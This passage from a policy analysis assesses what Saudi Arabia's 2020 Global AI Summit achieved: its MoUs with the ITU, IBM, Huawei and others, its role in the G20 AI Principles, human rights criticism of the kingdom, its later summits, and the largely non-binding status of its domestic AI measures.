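This fits the energy part of the 2020 MoU, and the same two organisations signed both agreements. But IBM and the Saudi government already had a working relationship in 2020, and Gunnar's remark suggests that it could have produced the emissions project without the MoU.

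### Results and the choice of suppliers

Of the five agreements, the one with the ITU has the clearest connection to a finished product, although its initial wording was among the most tentative. A follow-up in 2022 made the difference by giving the ITU a defined task and making SDAIA responsible for funding it. SDAIA's membership of the Digital Development Partnership is a plausible successor to the World Bank partnership, and the emissions project is a plausible successor to the IBM MoU. The results of the Huawei and Alibaba Cloud agreements remain unclear.

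Bloomberg's *Saudi Deal With Huawei for Arabic-Specific AI Risks U.S. Ire* (2020) warned that the deal could put Saudi Arabia at odds with the United States, a key partner that was pressing its allies to avoid Huawei. American officials argued that Huawei's equipment made 5G networks less secure because Chinese law could force the company to help China's security services. Huawei denied spying, saying that it was a private business that Beijing could not direct and that it would lose customers if it spied.

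SDAIA signed with IBM on the same day, which kept an American company in the group. The MoUs were not exclusive and did not commit SDAIA to buy anything, so it did not have to choose between China and the United States. Huawei and IBM both offered training, for example, and a Saudi official could reasonably see the agreements as a way to compare suppliers and avoid depending on one of them.

Staying uncommitted is harder when buying computing hardware. In September 2026 Alswaha, the communications minister, was in Silicon Valley to attract AI companies to Saudi Arabia. The country plans to develop more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). That is about 30 times what its data centres could use at the start of the year, although the two figures may not measure exactly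 the same thing.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips used in such data centres, and the US government controls their export. The more Saudi Arabia relies on these chips, the more influence Washington will have over its dealings with companies like Huawei. In 2020, ignoring American objections to a training and language MoU was less risky because SDAIA's AI plans depended on far fewer chips.

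Cooperation with China remains easier when it involves no restricted hardware. In the second version of the readiness framework, the ITU thanks both Saudi Arabia and China's industry ministry. Four of the contributors are from a research academy under that ministry, and two are from SDAIA.

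## What the summit did for Saudi Arabia's standing in AI policy

SDAIA presented Saudi Arabia as a country that could bring others together. The kingdom held the G20 presidency and invited ministers, companies and UN officials to discuss AI while governments elsewhere were competing over it. Alyusuf (2020), in *MBS calls on all dreamers to join KSA to shape the future*, quoted Alghamdi describing the summit as an annual platform "bringing the East and the West" together. According to Arab News, Alghamdi also wanted AI to speed up sustainable development in poorer countries so that none fell behind. The crown prince's opening speech included a similar promise.

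This case has some merit. According to a press release on Zawya, the UN roadmap behind the summit's consultation on an advisory body had found that global discussions of AI left out many countries. A host outside Europe, the United States and China could help include them. But for Saudi Arabia to have a leading place in AI policy, other governments would also have to adopt rules or texts partly because of its work. If any date from 2020, they are most likely to be found at the G20.

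### Where the G20 AI Principles came from

The principles began at the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its council adopted the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May. Eighteen days later, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached their own version to a joint statement, in which they called the principles non-binding (G20, 2019). G20 leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* describes the Tsukuba text as the G20's first agreement on AI principles.

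Section 1 of the G20 (2019) text contains five principles, mainly for those who build and run AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, and reduce inequality.
- Those who develop and use it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including freedom and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should learn enough about its decision to challenge it.
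- Systems should be secure and safe throughout their life, with records that let others trace how they reached a result.
- Those who develop and use AI should answer for how it works.

Section 2 recommends that governments invest in research, build up shared data and infrastructure, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries.

The G20's 2019 text "supports" Section 1 but only "takes note of" Section 2, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without endorsing it. Governments had backed duties that fell largely on developers but were more careful about their own.

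### What the Saudi presidency added

The G20 digital economy ministers removed that difference under the Saudi presidency. In their declaration of 22 July 2020, they reaffirmed their human-centred approach to AI and supported both sections (G20, 2020). Each government also committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". The change was modest because the ministers set no deadline and did not ask governments to report their progress, and a government could cite its national priorities as a reason to do very little.

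The ministers also published a list of national policies that could help put the principles into practice. The presidency compiled it with the OECD's support by asking countries for examples. The list includes ethics principles, self-assessment guides for organisations, rules for governments' own use of AI, and digital education for children. Two entries, data authorities and national AI centres, closely resemble SDAIA and its NCAI, so Saudi Arabia may have offered its own institutions as examples, although the list does not link entries to countries.

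A list like this can save officials in other countries some work, but it was not a set of agreed standards. The ministers only "note" it and say that including a policy does not mean endorsing it. Few of the policies had existed long enough for anyone to evaluate them.

Saudi Arabia also added a dialogue on trustworthy AI in the pandemic response, held on 1 June 2020. Experts from government, business and universities discussed what governments should do with AI and whether AI should stay on the G20's agenda, Saudi Gazette reported. The ministers welcomed the dialogue and called for more like it.

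None of this came from the AI summit, which took place three months later. Arab News' *At Global AI Summit, Saudi Arabia launches new policy, signs tech agreements* (2020) reports that Alswaha, the communications minister, chaired the G20's digital economy task force. The ministers had already finished their declaration when a summit panel discussed how to implement the principles.

Alswaha later claimed much more for the presidency, saying at the second Global AI Summit in September 2022 that in 2020 Saudi Arabia "drove global consensus towards the OECD principles of trustworthy AI". SDAIA included the remark in its press release, *The 2022 Global AI Summit Begins* (PR Newswire, 2022).

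The G20 had agreed on the AI principles under Japan a year earlier, and the crown prince's own speech in 2020 recalled that the G20 had stressed the importance of AI at its summit in Japan, according to Mubasher. Saudi Arabia could more fairly be credited with keeping the members behind that agreement and persuading them to support its second half. The consensus was limited to the G20.

Saudi Arabia also took until June 2025 to join the OECD's original Recommendation, as one of ten non-member countries to do so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The delay made little practical difference because the G20 version is so similar, but it is awkward for a government that says it led others towards the OECD's principles.

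### The missing joint declaration

Before the summit, SDAIA had suggested that participants would try to draw up specific recommendations together for national AI strategies after the pandemic, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Wednesday… 1St Day For Global Ai Summit* (2020). The Global AI Summit (2020) factsheet also listed a "roadmap for the future of AI" among the aims.

There is no known joint declaration, roadmap or set of recommendations from the summit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh: A Global Destination for AI Events*, a report on the closing day, mentions none. It says the summit "called for an international framework" for cooperation on data and AI, but this probably refers to the MoU with the ITU, which the same article describes in almost the same words. That MoU was between Saudi Arabia and one UN agency, so it does not represent a shared position of the governments that attended.

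The consultation on a UN advisory body was also small. The press release on Zawya lists four participating countries: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ethiopia. Yu Ping Chan, a UN official, opened the session by explaining the Secretary-General's plan. The speakers were Almishari of the NIC, Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, and Bruce Walker Ferguson, president of the American University of Iraq, Sulaimani. Ferguson talked about making education cheaper and more efficient, which has little to do with how a UN body should work.

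In December 2024, Alghamdi listed this session among Saudi Arabia's contributions to the global AI agenda, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President*. There is no evidence that the session influenced the body the UN eventually set up.

### Human rights criticism

The sharpest objection to Saudi leadership in AI policy concerns the government's human rights record. Nineteen days before the summit, Human Rights Watch (2020) launched a campaign against what it called "image laundering". It argued that the government was spending billions of dollars on major events to distract from abuses, above all the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents. It also cited waves of arrests, credible allegations of torture, and air strikes on civilians in Yemen.

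The campaign was about concerts, sport and culture. Human Rights Watch mentioned the G20 presidency but not the AI summit. Its best evidence came from the government's own plans for entertainment and leisure, which aimed partly to improve the country's image abroad. That evidence does not show why SDAIA held a conference on AI.

Human Rights Watch also said companies should refuse work whose sole or main purpose is to cover up abuses. If an event mainly serves another purpose but still risks improving an abuser's reputation, it said, companies should reduce that risk, for example by speaking out. The AI summit had other purposes, including a national strategy and several agreements. By this standard, a company could have attended but should have considered raising the abuses. The speeches that Arab News and Saudi Gazette reported do not mention them.

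Other G20 events that year drew open protest, the Deccan Herald reported in November 2020. The mayors of Paris, Los Angeles, London and New York declined invitations. At Think 20, a related conference, the economist Joseph Stiglitz asked in his keynote address for a moment of silence for Khashoggi and for women detained after opposing the ban on women driving. But no state boycotted the leaders' summit. Karen Young of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, thought the online format had helped the hosts, since leaders who would not have wanted to be photographed in Riyadh risked less by attending remotely.

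Young's point also applies to the AI summit, which was mostly online, though nobody is known to have turned down an invitation to it. The Deccan Herald also quoted Khalid al-Falih, the Saudi investment minister, whom a reporter had asked whether bad publicity had put off investors. He answered that "investors are not journalists" and that they wanted an effective government they could trust. His answer does not address the abuses, though it may describe investors fairly.

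Yeshimabeit Milner, who runs the American organisation Data for Black Lives, agreed to speak at the 2022 Global AI Summit on a panel called "AI Through the Lens of Equality", but later withdrew and joined a boycott organised by the campaign website SumOfUs, Middle East Eye (2022) reported. Milner withdrew over the imprisonment of Salma al-Shahab, a Saudi doctoral student at Leeds in England, whom the authorities had detained in January 2021 during a holiday at home. A court first sentenced al-Shahab to six years for tweets calling for rights in the country. An appeal court raised the sentence to 34 years, followed by a travel ban of the same length.

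Milner had seen the invitation as a chance to speak honestly to thousands of researchers and officials about the harm algorithms can do, but withdrew, refusing to "sanitise or rebrand violence for the purpose of access, power, or profit". More than 200 others were due to speak, so one withdrawal hardly affected the programme. It did expose a contradiction, because Alswaha had said on the summit's opening day that "we cannot afford for algorithms to be biased or sexist" while al-Shahab was in prison for posts that included support for women's rights. Middle East Eye's article contains no Saudi reply to Milner.

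The part of this criticism most relevant to AI concerns surveillance. Human Rights Watch cited a finding by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research centre, that spyware had infected the phone of a prominent Saudi activist in Canada in 2018. Whoever controlled the spyware could read the activist's messages and secretly switch on the phone's microphone and camera. AI could make this kind of monitoring cheaper by searching messages and recordings that nobody has time to review.

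The issue returned in December 2024, when Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which was separate from the Global AI Summit. Saudi Arabia opened the forum with a "Riyadh AI Declaration" calling for AI that is fair and open to all, a worldwide digital identity system, and protection from "unauthorised surveillance". Duaa Dhainy of the European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights replied that "Saudi Arabia uses technology to maintain power, not to benefit humanity", according to Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters*. Dhainy feared that the state would use AI to pursue activists. Protection from "unauthorised" surveillance would not address that fear, because the state could authorise its own surveillance.

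Saudi officials declined to comment to Computer Weekly. A UN spokesman defended the choice of host, saying that agreement on digital rules required dialogue with all countries. The UN also said that the Secretary-General did not intend to support the declaration and that Saudi Arabia had not asked other countries at the summit to do so. Dialogue is a better reason to hold a meeting in Riyadh than to follow Saudi Arabia's lead. The G20 principles refer to human rights, freedom and privacy, so critics can judge the country by a text that its own presidency asked others to support.

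### The later summits and the Bletchley series

The Global AI Summit has grown quickly, by SDAIA's own figures. The first had about 60 speakers from 20 countries. The third, in September 2024, had more than 450 speakers from 100 countries and over 30,000 delegates, according to PR Newswire's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action to Guarantee AI Innovation* (2024). SDAIA also counted more than 80 agreements and MoUs, but the 2020 agreements had mixed results, which is a reason to give that number little weight.

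The later editions did produce joint texts. In 2022, Saudi Arabia and the 10 other members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of governments, signed a declaration on using AI to benefit humanity. PR Newswire's *Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) announces Riyadh AI Declaration* (2022) lists the other signatories as Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan and Rwanda. None is among the leading developers of AI, but the list gives some support to SDAIA's claim that it involves developing countries. At the 2024 edition, Saudi Arabia and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization launched a charter on AI for the Islamic world.

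In 2024, SDAIA and the OECD took a more practical step by signing an MoU to track AI incidents in the Middle East using Arabic-language data (PR Newswire, *SDAIA and OECD Sign MoU to Enhance AI Incident Monitoring*, 2024). Monitoring that leaves out Arabic sources will miss many failures and harms in the region, so SDAIA could contribute something the OECD needed.

The summit has not been the annual platform Alghamdi described. SDAIA held the second summit two years after the first, and the third two years after that. On 6 August 2026 it moved the fourth to 7–9 September 2027, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). SDAIA said its international partners had asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was developing so fast. This is plausible, since an AI policy agenda can go out of date within months, but the delay leaves three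 years between the third and fourth summits.

The Saudi conference is separate from the intergovernmental series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. South Korea hosted the next summit in that series in 2024, followed by France in 2025 and India in February 2026. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are due to host in 2027 and 2028. SDAIA runs every Global AI Summit and holds it in Riyadh.

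Saudi Arabia can rightly say that it held a global AI summit three years before Britain did. However, there is no sign that the series Britain began at Bletchley Park grew out of the Riyadh one. The Bletchley series now attracts more senior politicians, and more than 20 heads of state attended its meeting in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates, not Saudi Arabia, will be the first Gulf country to host the series.

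### Which Saudi measures are binding

At home, Saudi Arabia has produced much more guidance on AI than law.

| Measure | Purpose | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Protects personal data | Yes |
| AI Ethics Principles (2022) | Help developers consider ethics at each stage of building a system | No |
| Guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes | Advise on the use of these technologies | No |
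| OECD Recommendation on AI (joined in 2025) | Sets international principles for trustworthy AI | No |
| National AI Risk Management Framework (2026) | Gives organisations a common way to manage risks | No, as described at its launch |
| Statute of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (2026) | Gives the centre a legal basis | For the centre, not for AI developers |

SDAIA launched the ethics principles at the 2022 summit as a "practical guide", and has since run a programme that offers early adopters incentives to follow them. A voluntary guide suits a government that promised investors welcoming laws, and SDAIA can revise it more quickly than a law when the technology changes. But the organisations with most to hide have little reason to volunteer, and a person whom an AI system has treated unfairly cannot rely on the guide in court.

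The risk management framework of July 2026 is more specific. It sets out one method for government bodies and private companies to identify, assess, treat and monitor AI risks. *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (Arab News, 2026) describes it as a national reference to "guide" them, and *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) presents it as a way to help organisations manage risks. A shared method could still matter if ministries began to require it in their contracts with AI suppliers.

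The ethics centre, ICAIRE, is in Riyadh and gives policy advice and training on AI ethics. The Saudi cabinet approved its statute on 4 August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). Sponsorship by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gives the centre an international standing that SDAIA could not have created alone, though the centre can only advise other governments.

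UNESCO also chose Riyadh for its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, scheduled for 14–17 September 2026. Arab News' *Global technology leaders to gather in Riyadh for UNESCO AI ethics forum* (2026) reported that officials and technology leaders would discuss how to benefit from AI's rapid development while keeping its use responsible. The choice of city is better evidence of Saudi Arabia's standing as a host than SDAIA's own attendance figures, because an outside body made it. The forum is for discussion and cannot make rules for the countries that attend.
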